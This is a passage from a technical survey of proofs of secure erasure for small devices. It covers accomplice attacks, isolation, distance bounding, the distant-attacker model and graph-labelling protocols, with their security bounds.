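All these protocols require the verifier to send as much data as the device can store. At the speed of the 2010 experiments, 11,000 bytes per second, sending a gigabyte would take about 25 hours. The device could instead compute the data from a short seed, but this can be slower. When Karame and Li tried it on a MicaZ sensor, the sensor filled 0.77 KB of memory per second, less than a tenth of its download speed, and used four times as much energy per byte as downloading.

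When many sensors are within radio range, Perito and Tsudik suggest broadcasting the same random data to all of them at once. If the sensors also shared one key, every honest sensor would return the same tag, so a cheating sensor could ignore the data and repeat a reply it overheard from a neighbour. The verifier therefore sends each sensor its own random key after the shared data. Broadcasting saves the verifier time but doesn't reduce the energy each sensor uses.

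Separate keys don't help if another device is actively helping the cheating sensor. That device can record the fill and the key, compute the tag in its own memory, and send it to the sensor, which passes it on to the verifier. The sensor needs room only for the tag and can keep nearly all its old data. The counting argument limits only what the sensor can compute from its own memory, so it doesn't rule out this attack.

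Bursuc and colleagues point out that the protocol can't stop a device from delegating its reply to an accomplice unless the device is isolated. Perito and Tsudik assume isolation and suggest jamming the device's radio to enforce it. The verifier can't detect a delegated reply from its timing, because an honest sensor needs up to a minute and a half to compute the tag, and a faster accomplice could finish well within that time.

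## Keeping outside help out: isolation and timed replies

Like the protocols that use an authentication code, the eight-block protocol fails if an accomplice keeps the fill and supplies the answers:

1. The verifier sends the eight random blocks. The device forwards each one to the accomplice and keeps none of them.
2. The verifier asks for block five.
3. The device forwards the question, and the accomplice looks up the block and sends it back.
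4. The device passes the block on, and the verifier finds that it is correct.

The device needs room for only one block and a small forwarding program. It is certain to pass every round, so extra rounds don't help the verifier. If the verifier uses radio, the device may not have to take part, because the accomplice can listen to the fill and reply, pretending to be the device.

The same attack works against every protocol without a time limit, since the accomplice can do any calculation an honest device can. A secret key doesn't prevent this, because malware can send it to the accomplice. One accomplice could also help many infected devices in turn. Bursuc and colleagues write that outsourcing leaves these protocols "trivially defeated", and that designers have long known this.

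Trujillo-Rasua's *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* proves that every erasure protocol fails if an accomplice may be arbitrarily close. In any run that an honest device would pass, an accomplice in the same place with the same keys could send the same messages at the same times. The verifier couldn't tell the difference, even though the device being tested had stored nothing. The verifier therefore has to restrict either whom the device can talk to or how close an accomplice can be.

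### What isolation takes

The usual restriction is the isolation assumption, under which the device cannot communicate with an accomplice during the run. The two may still have communicated shortly before it.

The jamming that Perito and Tsudik suggest would drown out other devices with radio noise. It has to be selective because the verifier and the prover still need to communicate. Trujillo-Rasua objects that an attacker can get around selective jamming and that it may be illegal in some standard wireless bands. *SPEED* (Ammar, Daniels and colleagues, 2018) adds that selective jamming is difficult to implement and requires extra hardware.

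A Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, avoids the legal problem, but somebody has to put each device inside it. For a device on a wired network, the verifier can disconnect every cable except the one linking it to the verifier, then check that the device has no hidden radio.

A proof of erasure can sometimes tolerate a slow hidden channel. Suppose a wired device has one that carries one kilobit per second, and the verifier sends a one-gigabyte fill over a fast cable. The device can't forward much of the fill before the challenges begin, and it can safely drop only the blocks it has forwarded. But a slow channel is enough to cheat if the accomplice can overhear the fill, because the channel then only has to carry the questions and answers. It is also enough if the device computes the fill from a short seed, because the accomplice then needs only the seed.

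### SPEED and the trusted software module

SPEED was an early attempt to do without jamming. Ammar and colleagues designed it for very small devices, with about 10 KB of working memory and 100 KB of program memory, that different users might rent in turn. It relies on a trusted software module in the device's flash memory. Other programs can't read or change the module, and can start it only at two fixed entry points. The module checks every new application before installing it and rejects any that contains a forbidden instruction.

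To erase a device, the verifier and the module carry out these steps:

1. The verifier chooses a string of random bits and sends a hash of it, so that it can't change the string later.
2. The device sends a random bit. The verifier combines it with the next bit of its own string by XOR and replies immediately. They repeat this for the whole string while the device measures the round-trip times.
3. The device recovers the verifier's string, compares it with the hash, and checks that the longest round-trip time is short enough.
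4. If both checks succeed, the module overwrites the memory, computes an authentication code over it, and returns the code.

The second step is distance bounding, which means timing replies so that only a party within a certain distance could have sent them. The device sends a bit and times the verifier's reply. Because the verifier can't reply before it receives the bit, and no signal travels faster than light, a fast enough reply shows that the verifier is near. This keeps distant strangers from erasing the device. Protecting against the outsourcing attack would require the verifier to measure how far away the device is, which it doesn't do.

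SPEED therefore needs another defence against outsourcing. Ammar and colleagues assume that the trusted module lets the device communicate only with the verifier during the run, so software, rather than a jammer, isolates the device. They also assume that a trusted party installed the module, that the module has no bugs, and that nobody tampers with the hardware.

SPEED needs few resources if it has a trustworthy module. In the experiment, the verifier's random string was 128 bytes long, and its length doesn't depend on the size of the memory. SPEED's code took up about 3 KB, and computing the authentication code took 6.8 seconds with the faster of two methods.

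SPEED's module overwrites the memory with a default value or with bytes from the exchanged strings, so the result is easy to compress. If an attacker replaced the module, the device could therefore compute the correct code without erasing anything. SPEED is suitable only if the verifier trusts the company that prepared the device and installed the module, and worries only about later users.

### Timing the prover instead

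In Trujillo-Rasua's approach, the verifier times the device's replies. His 2019 paper defines a distant attacker as one who can read, block, change or invent any message on the network but is at least a certain distance from the verifier.

In his protocol, the device and the verifier use a shared key and two fresh random numbers to generate the same large diagram of states, which is meant to fill the device's memory. Each state carries one bit and has two arrows leading to other states. In each round, the verifier sends a random 0 or 1, and the device follows the corresponding arrow and returns the bit of the state it reaches. The verifier checks the bit and how long the reply took.

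The security proof is symbolic, which means it treats each message as an indivisible object that a participant either has or doesn't have. It can reveal logical flaws, such as a way for a distant accomplice to answer in time, but it can't describe a device that has stored 90 per cent of a message. Trujillo-Rasua separately calculates the chance that a device passes the check if it permanently leaves out part of the diagram, but he doesn't look for the best way to cheat.

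Bursuc and colleagues object that fast replies don't rule out attackers who compute in advance or adapt to earlier challenges. For example, a cheater can discard states that the verifier's future challenges can no longer reach.

The attack defeats the protocol if an accomplice can contact the device between rounds. From any state, the next challenge can lead to only two others, so the accomplice, which has the whole diagram, can send the two corresponding bits before each round. The device then answers correctly and on time while storing only two bits of a diagram that should have filled its memory. Timing can't reveal the attack because every reply comes from the nearby device. A secure protocol must also prevent an accomplice from usefully preparing the device for the next challenge.

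### The distant-attacker model

In 2024, Bursuc and colleagues set out a model for this, covering protocols they call proofs of secure erasure with distance bounding (PoSE-DB). Each protocol has four parameters: the number of memory blocks m, the block size w in bits, the number of questions r the verifier asks, and the time limit Δ for each reply.

A run has three phases. In the initialisation phase, which has no time limit, the verifier sends a random starting value, and the device uses it to generate the data that fills its memory. In the interactive phase, the verifier sends r random challenges one after another and records each reply and its round-trip time. In the verification phase, the verifier accepts only if every reply is correct and every round-trip time is below Δ.

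Five algorithms specify what happens in these phases. The last column shows what they do in the protocol that sends the whole fill.

| Algorithm | Purpose | If the verifier sends the whole fill |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | Fixes the public data and the set of possible starting values | The set contains every string of mw bits |
| Precmp | Turns the starting value into the contents of the memory | The device stores the string as m blocks |
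| Chal | Draws a random challenge | The verifier picks a position from 1 to m |
| Resp | Computes the reply | The device looks up the block at that position |
| Vrfy | Checks the reply | The verifier compares the block with its own copy |

Resp has to be very fast because the time limit must allow for the time an honest device needs to run it, and an accomplice can use that time too. Looking up a block is fast enough, but computing an authentication code over the whole memory is far too slow.

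The model splits the adversary in two. The distant attacker has unlimited memory and computing power. The local device has at most M bits to work with, because the rest of its memory holds the data it wants to keep. Each round then proceeds as follows:

1. The distant attacker, who knows the whole fill and all earlier challenges, chooses M bits and puts them in the device's memory.
2. The verifier draws a new challenge and sends it to the device.
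3. The device has to reply using only the challenge and those M bits.

The adversary wins if all r replies are correct. The distant attacker may rewrite all of the device's memory before every round, so the model covers the two-bit attack on the earlier protocol. The distant attacker's only restriction is that it can't act between a challenge and its reply.

The model doesn't represent time explicitly but assumes that the time limit keeps the distant attacker out. Under that assumption, the proofs show how much the local device must have stored. If the limit used in practice is long enough for the distant attacker to help, the proofs don't apply.

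The model is stricter than the one cryptographers use for proofs of space, in which a prover shows that it has set aside a certain amount of storage. According to Bursuc and colleagues, the prover in that model gets no help during the challenges. Their own model also covers protocols in which the device computes the fill from a short seed, but these require a further limit on how many hashes the device can compute before its reply is due.

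### Why changing the memory between rounds doesn't help

An accomplice that can rewrite the device's memory before every challenge gains nothing from doing so if the verifier draws each challenge independently.

For a given fill, each possible state of the device's memory lets it answer some share of the m questions correctly. Let p be the highest such share. Earlier challenges reveal nothing about the next one, so whatever the accomplice puts in the memory, the chance of passing the next round is at most p. The chance of passing all r rounds is therefore at most p^r. The cheater can reach this bound by choosing the best state at the start and never changing it.

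In the eight-block example, the accomplice could leave out block three in one round and block six in the next. The device would still pass each round with probability 7/8, the same as if block three were left out every time.

The argument fails if the verifier avoids repeating questions. Suppose it asks for all eight blocks in a random order. Without help, a device that lacks one block is certain to fail. With an accomplice, it fails only if the first question is about the missing block. Otherwise, the accomplice replaces the block just asked for, which won't come up again, with the missing one. The device then passes every remaining round, so its overall chance of passing is 7/8. The verifier should therefore allow repeats.

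The verifier draws new challenges each round but draws the fill only once per run. A few fills may suit the cheater, for example because they are easy to compress, and such a fill helps it in every round. In general, if the cheater passes a single round with probability at most p for all but a share e of the fills, it passes all r rounds with probability at most p^r + e, so adding rounds reduces only the p^r term.

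### The bound for a fill sent by the verifier

For the protocol that sends the whole fill, Bursuc and colleagues prove that a cheater passes with probability at most

(1 − ⌈(mw − m − w − M + 1)/w⌉ / m)^r + m(m + 1) · 2^(−w)

where:

- m is the number of blocks in the memory.
- w is the number of bits in a block.
- M is the largest number of bits the cheater uses for answering, so it keeps mw − M bits for itself.
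- r is the number of rounds.
- The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up to the next whole number.

The bound applies if M is at most mw − m − w, which means the cheater must keep at least m + w bits, or one bit for every block in the memory plus one whole block. The proof also requires 2^w to be at least m + 3, which blocks of ordinary length easily satisfy. If the cheater keeps less, a weaker bound of (1 − 1/m)^r + 2^(M − mw) still holds.

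The rounded-up number is how many of the m questions the cheater must get wrong for nearly every fill. To derive it, Bursuc and colleagues extend the counting argument from exact copies of the fill to approximate ones. As in the eight-block example, each state of the cheater's memory amounts to one guess at the whole fill. The number of fills that differ from this guess in exactly j blocks is

C(m, j) · (2^w − 1)^j

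where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j blocks out of m. The cheater's memory has at most 2^M states, so the cheater can have a nearly correct guess for only a limited number of fills.

There are at most 2^m ways to choose which blocks are wrong, so the bound subtracts m bits from the amount the cheater keeps. It subtracts another w bits for rounding. The second term of the bound, m(m + 1) · 2^(−w), covers the rare fills for which the cheater makes fewer mistakes.

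Suppose a memory of 128 KB has 4,096 blocks of 256 bits, and the cheater keeps old data in an eighth of it, or 16 KB. If it simply drops 512 blocks of the fill, it fails to answer 512 of the 4,096 possible questions. According to the bound, no strategy can reduce this below 496, except for a negligible share of fills. The cheater's chance of passing one round is therefore at most 87.9 per cent, compared with 87.5 per cent for dropping blocks. After 100 rounds, it is at most about 1 in 400,000. The weaker bound only limits the chance after 100 rounds to 97.6 per cent, because it guarantees just one wrong answer among the 4,096 questions, however much the cheater keeps.

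Short blocks make the second term a problem. Traditional distance-bounding protocols exchange single bits, and Bursuc and colleagues point to the EMV standard for payment cards, which times 32-bit packets. With 4,096 blocks of 32 bits, the second term is about 0.4 per cent, and adding rounds can't bring the bound below that. With 65,536 such blocks, or 256 KB, it exceeds 100 per cent and the bound is useless. A cheater may succeed less often than the bound allows, but the verifier's only proof of that would be the weaker bound. Blocks of 256 bits avoid the problem but take longer to send.

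### From a time limit to a distance

A challenge and its reply have to cover the distance between verifier and accomplice twice. If c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second, the greatest distance from which an accomplice can answer within a time limit Δ is

d = c · Δ / 2.

| Time limit | Greatest distance of an accomplice |
|---|---|
| 1 nanosecond | 15 centimetres |
| 1 microsecond | 150 metres |
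| 1 millisecond | 150 kilometres |

These distances assume that the accomplice needs no time to find the answer. A real accomplice would have to be somewhat closer, but the verifier doesn't know how fast the accomplice's hardware is. The verifier also can't rely on the slower speed of signals in optical fibre, about two thirds the speed of light, because the accomplice might use radio.

The verifier also has to calculate an accomplice's maximum distance from the full time limit, including the time an honest device needs to send its reply. The MicaZ sensor's radio, at its nominal speed, takes about one millisecond to send a 256-bit block. A cheating device could store the first half of every block and start sending it immediately. It would then have half a millisecond to get the second half from an accomplice up to 75 kilometres away. The device would pass every round with only half the fill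 in its memory.

The accuracy of the clock matters too. In SPEED, the small device had to do the timing, and its 10-megahertz processor could only measure time to within 100 nanoseconds, or distance to within 15 metres. Ammar and colleagues got this down to 3 metres by using a ranging function built into the radio chip. If the verifier times the prover instead, it can use better equipment, but the prover still has to reply quickly and consistently. One late reply from an honest prover makes the verifier reject the whole run, so the time limit has to be above the device's average response time.

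Bursuc and colleagues didn't test how fast a real device could answer. They estimate from published results on distance bounding over Bluetooth that 128 rounds would take around 10 seconds, or about 78 milliseconds per round. This figure doesn't show how much of each round would be timed. If all of it were, an accomplice could be more than 11,000 kilometres away.

### What the verifier still has to assume

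The verifier can't tell from the protocol which device is responding, because the two sides exchange no identities and share no keys. An infected sensor could stay silent while a clean one of the same type in the same room passes the test in its place. Bursuc and colleagues assume that the verifier identifies the device by other means, such as looking at it. A technician who plugs a cable into a particular machine could do this, but it is harder for a verifier who connects from another building.

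The verifier also has to assume that no accomplice is close enough to help the prover reply within the time limit. An accomplice could be any device that can store data and communicate, such as a phone in somebody's pocket. No time limit can rule out a memory chip hidden inside the prover, because the chip is almost no distance away.

With a limit of one millisecond, an accomplice could answer from anywhere in an area too large to search. A limit of one microsecond might shrink that area to one building and its surroundings, and a verifier could then reasonably combine timing with physical isolation. The verifier would switch off, remove or disconnect other machines nearby and rely on the time limit to rule out help from farther away. This is much harder in a data centre, where thousands of other machines may be within 150 metres.

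## Computing the fill on the device from a short seed

The verifier can avoid sending a fill as large as the memory by sending a short seed, say 32 bytes, and letting the device compute the fill. But then the counting argument no longer holds, because a cheating device can keep the seed, discard the fill, and recompute a block when the verifier asks for it. So the verifier has to make sure that recomputing a missing block takes longer than the time limit for a reply.

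Simple ways of computing the fill don't achieve this. If block i is the hash of the seed and the number i, the cheater can recompute any block with a single hash and keep its old data in nearly all the memory. If each block is the hash of the one before it, the last block takes a long time to compute from the seed, but the cheater can store every hundredth block. It can then answer any question with at most 99 hashes and use 99 per cent of the memory for other data.

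### Graph labelling

The protocols that solve this problem describe the computation as a graph, which is a set of nodes with arrows between them. No sequence of arrows leads back to its starting point. If an arrow leads from node u to node v, then u is a predecessor of v. Each node gets a label, typically of 256 bits, by the rule

l(v) = h(v, l(v1), l(v2), …, l(vd))

where h is a hash function and v1 to vd are the predecessors of v. A node without predecessors gets the label h(v). The seed determines which hash function the device uses, for example by forming part of every input. A new seed therefore changes all the labels, and nobody can compute them before the verifier has chosen it.

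Each node should have only a few predecessors. With many, the hash input would be long, and a cheater could hash it piece by piece, as it could with a plain hash of the whole fill. A proof that uses a random oracle would not account for this attack, because a random oracle needs the complete input before it returns anything. *Security against space-restricted physical attacks* (Kazana, 2012) therefore applies the hash function only to inputs a few labels long.

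The device stores only some of the labels and discards the rest. If it stored all of them, a cheater could drop any one label and recompute it with one hash, because its predecessors' labels would still be in memory.

### An example with six nodes

Suppose a device has room for three labels, as well as a little working memory, and has to end up with the labels of nodes 4, 5 and 6 in this graph:

- l(1) = h(1)
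- l(2) = h(2, l(1))
- l(3) = h(3, l(2))
- l(4) = h(4, l(3))
- l(5) = h(5, l(3), l(4))
- l(6) = h(6, l(4), l(5))

An honest device computes the first three labels in the same space, each overwriting the one before. It puts l(4) in the second space and l(5) in the third, and then writes l(6) over l(3).

A cheater that drops l(6) can restore it with one hash, because it still has l(4) and l(5). Restoring l(4) takes four hashes, because the cheater has to compute l(1), l(2) and l(3) first. Restoring l(5) also takes four hashes, because the cheater has l(4) but not l(3), which it also needs.

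An easy way to repair the weak point is to make nodes 3 and 5 the predecessors of node 6, so that l(6) = h(6, l(3), l(5)). Restoring l(6) then takes four hashes as well. But instead of keeping one of the three labels that the verifier asks for, the cheater can keep l(3), which an honest device would have overwritten. The table shows how many hashes the cheater needs for each question in the repaired graph.

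| Labels the cheater keeps | Question about node 4 | Question about node 5 | Question about node 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| l(4) and l(5) | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| l(4) and l(6) | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| l(5) and l(6) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| l(3) and l(5) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| l(3) only | 1 | 2 | 3 |

If the cheater stores l(3) and l(5), it can answer every question with at most one hash and has a third of the memory free. If it stores only l(3), it needs up to three hashes but has two thirds free. A secure graph must not allow such shortcuts, whichever labels the cheater keeps.

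### The pebbling game

Cryptographers use a game to count the memory and time these strategies need. A pebble on a node means that its label is in memory. The player may put a pebble on a node only if all its predecessors have pebbles, and may remove pebbles at any time. Instead of adding a new pebble, the player may move one from a predecessor, which corresponds to writing the new label over the old one. The memory used, in labels, is the largest number of pebbles on the graph at once. The number of hashes is the number of times the player puts or moves a pebble onto a node.

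In an erasure protocol, a cheater begins each question with some pebbles already on the graph. The last row of the table shows a game that starts with one pebble, on node 3.

The game doesn't cover everything a real cheater could do. For example, a cheater could store the XOR of two labels in the space of one, then recover either label after computing the other. According to Bursuc and colleagues, other researchers extended the game to cover such combinations and showed that, if certain conjectures held, the extended game would cover every cheater with little loss. Later work disproved the conjectures, so a proof about pebbles alone is incomplete evidence of security.

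### The first two graph-based protocols

Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs published the first graph-based erasure protocol soon after Perito and Tsudik's protocol. In *One-time Computable and Uncomputable Functions* (2010), they constructed functions that a device can't compute with a certain amount of memory but can compute with slightly more. Each function has a short description, so the verifier doesn't have to send much, and the device must use nearly all its memory to compute it.

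The pyramid, one of the graphs in Kazana's thesis, has this property. It has N nodes in the bottom row, N − 1 in the next, and so on up to a single node at the top. Each node above the bottom row has the two nodes below it as predecessors. The player needs N pebbles to reach the top and can't do it with fewer, even with extra moves.

The drawback is that a pyramid with N nodes at the bottom has N(N + 1)/2 in total, so doubling the memory roughly quadruples the work. For 128 KB of memory and 256-bit labels, N is 4,096 and the device needs about 8.4 million hashes. For a gigabyte, it needs about 563 trillion, which would take six and a half days at a billion hashes per second. Gil-Pons and colleagues say the protocol by Dziembowski and colleagues erases the full memory and has a formal proof, but its running time also grows with the square of the memory size.

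In *Efficient Proofs of Secure Erasure*, Karvelas and Kiayias (2014) reduced the running time to quasilinear, so it grows only slightly faster than the memory, in exchange for what they call "slightly more relaxed security guarantees". But according to Gil-Pons and colleagues, the graph-based version provably erases only 1/32 of the memory. On a device with 128 KB, the proof guarantees the erasure of 4 KB and leaves the other 124 KB unverified. A cheater might be unable to use all that space in practice, but a verifier who wants to rule out hidden data can't rely on this.

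Karvelas and Kiayias also proposed a protocol that replaces the graph with hash functions that are hard to invert. Its proof assumes that the cheater can't compute any hashes while answering questions. Bursuc and colleagues write that they don't know how anyone could enforce this.

Neither of the graph-based protocols works with timed lookups against a distant accomplice, for different reasons. The proof by Dziembowski and colleagues requires at least part of a secret to stay on the device. In Kazana's version of this model, the device may communicate with an outside accomplice of unlimited memory, but may send it only a limited number of bits. The distant-attacker model lets the device send everything it stores, including the seed. In the protocol by Karvelas and Kiayias, the device has to compute labels after it receives the question, so even an honest device is too slow for timed rounds.

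Graphs designed for proofs of space have a similar problem to the 2014 protocol. Bursuc and colleagues point out that existing constructions need on the order of m log m blocks of memory to prove storage of m blocks. This hardly matters if the prover is a cloud server with memory to spare, but in a proof of erasure the prover could hide data in the extra memory. *Proof of Space from Stacked Expanders* describes proofs of secure erasure as mostly equivalent to functions that need a lot of memory to compute. Proofs of space also let the verifier check the result efficiently and, in some versions, keep checking that the prover still has the data. An erasure protocol needs neither feature, because the verifier can repeat the computation once and only needs to know what was in memory during the run.

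### Depth-robust graphs with many long paths

The graph-based protocol that Bursuc and colleagues published in 2024 separates the slow computation from the fast replies:

1. The verifier and the device agree on a graph and a list of m nodes whose labels will fill the memory.
2. The verifier sends a random seed. The device computes the labels, without a time limit, and stores those on the list.
3. In each of r timed rounds, the verifier asks for the label of a random node on the list. An honest device looks it up and sends it.
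4. The verifier computes the labels itself and checks the replies.

The verifier can do its own computation after the timed rounds, on an ordinary computer.

Security depends on the lengths of the paths in the graph. A path is a sequence of nodes in which each is a predecessor of the next, and its length here is the number of nodes. If the cheater has none of the labels on a path, it has to compute them all in order to get the last one, because each label depends on the one before it.

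Removing many nodes from a depth-robust graph still leaves a long path. Removing a node represents the cheater storing its label instead of computing it. Earlier work required only that one long path remain, which is enough if the verifier can ask about many nodes at once. In a timed round, however, the verifier asks about only one. If a single node out of 4,096 were slow to recompute, the verifier would pick it once in 4,096 rounds on average.

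Bursuc and colleagues therefore use a stronger definition. A graph with m listed nodes is (m, γ)-depth-robust if removing any set R of fewer than m nodes, from anywhere in the graph, leaves at least m − |R| of the listed nodes at the end of a path of length γ or more. Here |R| is the number of nodes in R.

For example, if a cheater stores 90 per cent as many labels as an honest device, at least 10 per cent of the questions will take it γ or more hashes to answer, whichever labels it stores. The repaired six-node graph fails this test for any γ above 1, because once nodes 3 and 5 are removed, no listed node is at the end of a path of more than one node.

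### Labelling the graph in place

An erasure protocol also requires that the device can compute the m labels in little more space than they finally occupy, which rules out many otherwise suitable graphs. If the device needed twice as much space, the verifier could fill only half of the memory. Bursuc and colleagues call this labelling the graph in place, and they allow the device space for the m stored labels plus a fixed number of extra labels, however large the memory is.

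They found no existing graph that met both requirements, so they built one. Their construction starts with a single node and doubles in size at each step:

1. Make two copies of the current graph, a left one and a right one.
2. Put a connector between them. This is a graph with equal numbers of inputs and outputs. For any selection of inputs, each paired with a different output, it contains a path for every pair, and no two of these paths share a node.
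3. Draw an arrow from each base node of the left copy to an input of the connector. The base nodes are the copies of the original single node, so their number doubles at each step.
4. Link the outputs of the connector to the right copy, using further, smaller connectors.

The connectors make it hard for a cheater to cut the graph in two by storing a few well-chosen labels, as it could with l(3) in the small example. The paths through a connector share no nodes, so one stored label can interrupt only one of them. Bursuc and colleagues prove that storing labels inside a connector never interrupts more connections than storing the same number of its input and output labels. They use this to show that, in a graph with 2^n base nodes, removing any set R of fewer than 2^n nodes leaves a path through at least 2^n − |R| of the base nodes.

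The protocol uses a graph with twice as many base nodes as the device has room for, and the device stores only the labels of the right half. Suppose the device has 128 KB of memory, enough for 4,096 labels, so the graph has 8,192 base nodes. A cheater that stores only 3,584 labels, to keep an eighth of the memory for itself, leaves a path through at least 8,192 − 3,584 = 4,608 base nodes. At most 4,096 of these are in the left half, so at least 512 are in the right half. The last 512 base nodes on the path each come after at least 4,096 others. At least 512 of the 4,096 possible questions therefore require the cheater to compute more than 4,000 hashes in a row.

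The device can still compute the labels in place because the connectors consist of butterfly graphs. In these graphs, two labels in one layer produce two labels in the next, so the device can compute both new labels and write them over the old pair. It computes the base labels of the left half, overwrites them as it works through the connector, and then computes the labels of the right half. The prototype program took up 3.4 KB, including the space for the hash values it was working on.

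For 2^n stored labels, the graph has on the order of 2^n · n² nodes, so the work per stored label grows with n², the square of the logarithm of the memory size. This is far less than with a pyramid, where the work per label grows with the memory size itself.

Few devices have room for a number of labels that is an exact power of two. The rest use two separate copies of the graph. The device labels the first copy, keeps only enough of those labels to fill the space the second copy won't need, and then labels the second copy in the remaining space. A device with 100 KB, which is room for 3,200 labels, could keep 1,152 labels from the first copy and all 2,048 from the second.

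### How many hashes fit into the time limit

A long path stops a cheating device only if the device can't compute the whole path in time. The proof therefore requires that q < γ, where q is the largest number of hashes the device can compute between receiving a question and having to answer it.

In the example with 128 KB of memory, γ is 4,096. If the device can compute 100,000 hashes per second, a time limit of 10 milliseconds gives q = 1,000 and the condition holds. But with a limit of 78 milliseconds, the average time per round that Bursuc and colleagues estimate for Bluetooth, the device could compute 7,800 hashes. The proof would no longer apply, so the verifier would have no guarantee, though the cheater might still fail because restoring a label can require many more hashes than there are nodes on the longest path to it.

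The time limit therefore has to prevent both recomputation of dropped data by the device and answers from a distant accomplice. Preventing recomputation is easier on devices with more memory, because γ grows in proportion to the number of stored labels.

The verifier should calculate q from the fastest hashing the hardware can do, since a cheater doesn't have to use the verifier's program. Many chips have special circuits for common hash functions. If the prover could have added such a circuit, the verifier can't calculate q from the chip's data sheet.

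The formal definition of q counts every hash the device computes, including those it computes in parallel. A device with many processors could therefore exceed γ hashes in total without getting near the end of a path, and the theorem as stated doesn't cover this case. But the central step of its proof depends on the order of the hashes along a path, so it should be possible to extend the result to parallel hashing by limiting the number of sequential steps instead of the total number of hashes.

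### The bound on cheating and its proof

If q is less than γ, Bursuc and colleagues prove that a cheater passes all r rounds with probability at most

(M'/m)^r + 2^(−w)

where m is the number of stored labels, w is the length of a label in bits, and M' is the number of whole labels that would fit in the cheater's M bits of memory, rounded up. This form of the bound applies to a restricted class of cheaters that don't guess. It also covers an accomplice who knows the seed and rewrites the device's memory before every round.

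A cheater that withholds an eighth of the memory from the fill has M'/m = 7/8. After 100 rounds, its chance of passing is at most about 1 in 630,000. No proof could improve the first term by much, because a cheater can reach it by storing M' of the m labels and hoping the verifier doesn't ask for the others.

The proof has two parts. The first shows that a cheater can answer at most as many questions as there are labels it can get from its memory. It considers m copies of the cheating device, all with the same memory contents. Each copy gets a different one of the m possible questions, and they all compute their hashes in step. When a copy uses a label that none of the copies has computed yet, that label must have come from the memory. Bursuc and colleagues call the nodes with such labels blue.

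Let b be the number of blue nodes. If b is less than m, the definition of depth-robustness applies to the graph without them, so at least m − b of the listed nodes are each at the end of a path of γ or more nodes, none of them blue. The cheater has to compute every label on such a path, one after another, and it can't finish in time because q is less than γ. So it can answer at most b of the m questions.

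The second part shows that b can't be greater than M', except for a tiny share of hash functions. A random function is a table of random outputs, and no method can shorten more than a small share of all such tables. But a cheater with too many blue nodes would provide a way to do it:

1. Write down the M bits in the cheater's memory.
2. Write down the table of the hash function, but leave out the labels of the blue nodes. This saves w bits for each.
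3. To restore the table, run the cheater on all m questions, using the written table to answer its hash queries. Whenever it uses a blue label, copy the label into the gap in the table.

This description is M − b·w bits longer than the original table. If b were greater than M', the description would be at least w bits shorter than the table, which can happen for at most a 2^(−w) fraction of all functions. This fraction is the second term of the bound. The argument holds however the cheater compresses, cuts up or combines labels, because it doesn't depend on how they are stored. It therefore avoids the weakness of proofs that rely on the pebbling game.

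### Cheaters that guess

The simple form of the bound applies to what Bursuc and colleagues call graph-restricted adversaries. Such an adversary may store anything, but during the timed rounds it computes only hashes that belong to the graph, with the correct labels as inputs, and never guesses an answer. The idea is that a sensible adversary knows which hashes would be useless and doesn't compute them.

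A general adversary may hash anything, including guesses at labels it doesn't know. This causes a problem in the third step of the compression argument. When the cheater hashes something that looks like a label, the person restoring the table can't tell whether it is the correct one. The description therefore has to include a note for each blue label that says where it first appears. There are m questions and about q hashes for each, so the note takes log m + log q bits, with logarithms to base 2. Leaving out a blue label now saves only

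w₀ = w − log m − log q

bits. The bound for general adversaries is the same as before with w₀ in place of w, both in the second term and in calculating M' from M.

With 4,096 labels of 256 bits and q = 1,000, w₀ is about 234, which raises the bound on the chance of passing one round from 87.5 to 95.7 per cent for a cheater that keeps an eighth of the memory. Over 100 rounds, the bound rises from 1 in 630,000 to about 1.3 per cent. If the cheater keeps less than about 11 KB of the 128 KB, M' is at least as large as m, and the bound is useless however many rounds are run.

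In their example, Bursuc and colleagues calculate that after 112 rounds, a graph-restricted cheater that keeps 6 KB of a 100 KB memory has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of escaping detection. Their theorem gives no guarantee in this example against a general adversary that can compute 13 or more hashes per round.

The gap may only reflect the method of proof. The extra bits are for the person restoring the table, and nothing suggests that a cheater could turn them into free memory. Bursuc and colleagues give no such attack and describe closing the gap as future work. But a verifier who wants a proof that covers every possible cheater has to use the weaker bound. Longer labels help, because each label saves more while the notes stay about the same length. With 512-bit labels, the share of the memory for which the general bound is useless falls from about 9 to about 4 per cent. However,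 longer labels also take longer to send, so the time limit has to be longer.

### A lighter version with shorter paths

On a device with a lot of memory, γ can be much larger than any realistic q. In the extended version of their paper, Bursuc and colleagues therefore reduce the work with their third protocol, which uses many separate copies of a small graph instead of one large graph. In their example, each copy provides 16 stored labels and has γ = 16. If the number of labels isn't a multiple of 16, the device adds part of another copy.

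The small graph requires 734 hashes, or about 46 for each stored label, whatever the size of the memory. With the large graph, storing m = 2^k labels takes

(k² + k + 3) · 2^(k+1) − 2

hashes. The table compares the two with a pyramid whose bottom row has as many nodes as the device has room for labels of 256 bits.

| Memory | Stored labels | Pyramid | Large graph | Copies of the small graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
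| 32 KB | 1,024 | 524,800 | 231,422 | 46,976 |
| 128 KB | 4,096 | 8.4 million | 1.3 million | 187,904 |
| 1 GB | 33.6 million | 563 trillion | 43.8 billion | 1.5 billion |

The bound on cheating stays the same, but it now holds only if the device can compute at most 15 hashes per round. For a device that computes 100,000 hashes per second, the time limit would have to be below 160 microseconds, including the time to send the question and the answer.

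The lighter protocol also fails more completely if the verifier sets the limit too high. A cheater that has time for 734 hashes can compute any label from the seed with working memory for only about 16 labels, or 512 bytes, so it can delete the entire fill and still answer every question. At 100,000 hashes per second, 734 hashes take about 7 milliseconds. With the large graph, a cheater that can compute a little more than γ hashes per round can't cheat this easily, because recomputing all the labels on the 128 KB device would take over a million hashes and nearly all of its memory.

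The verifier can also choose a size in between. Copies that each store 1,024 labels have γ = 1,024 and require about 226 hashes per label. For a gigabyte of memory, that is about five times the work required for the smallest copies but less than a fifth of the work for the large graph.

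## Choosing the number of challenges and reading the result

Whether the verifier sends the fill or the device computes it, a cheater that keeps a fraction f of the memory for itself passes one timed round with probability about 1 − f. Its chance of passing r rounds is therefore about (1 − f)^r. If the verifier wants this chance to be at most p, it needs

r ≥ ln p / ln(1 − f)

rounds, where ln is the natural logarithm. The verifier has to choose both numbers: f is the smallest retained fraction it wants to catch, and p is the risk it accepts of missing a cheater that keeps that much.

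| Retained fraction f | Rounds for p = 1 in 1,000 | Rounds for p = 1 in 1,000,000 |
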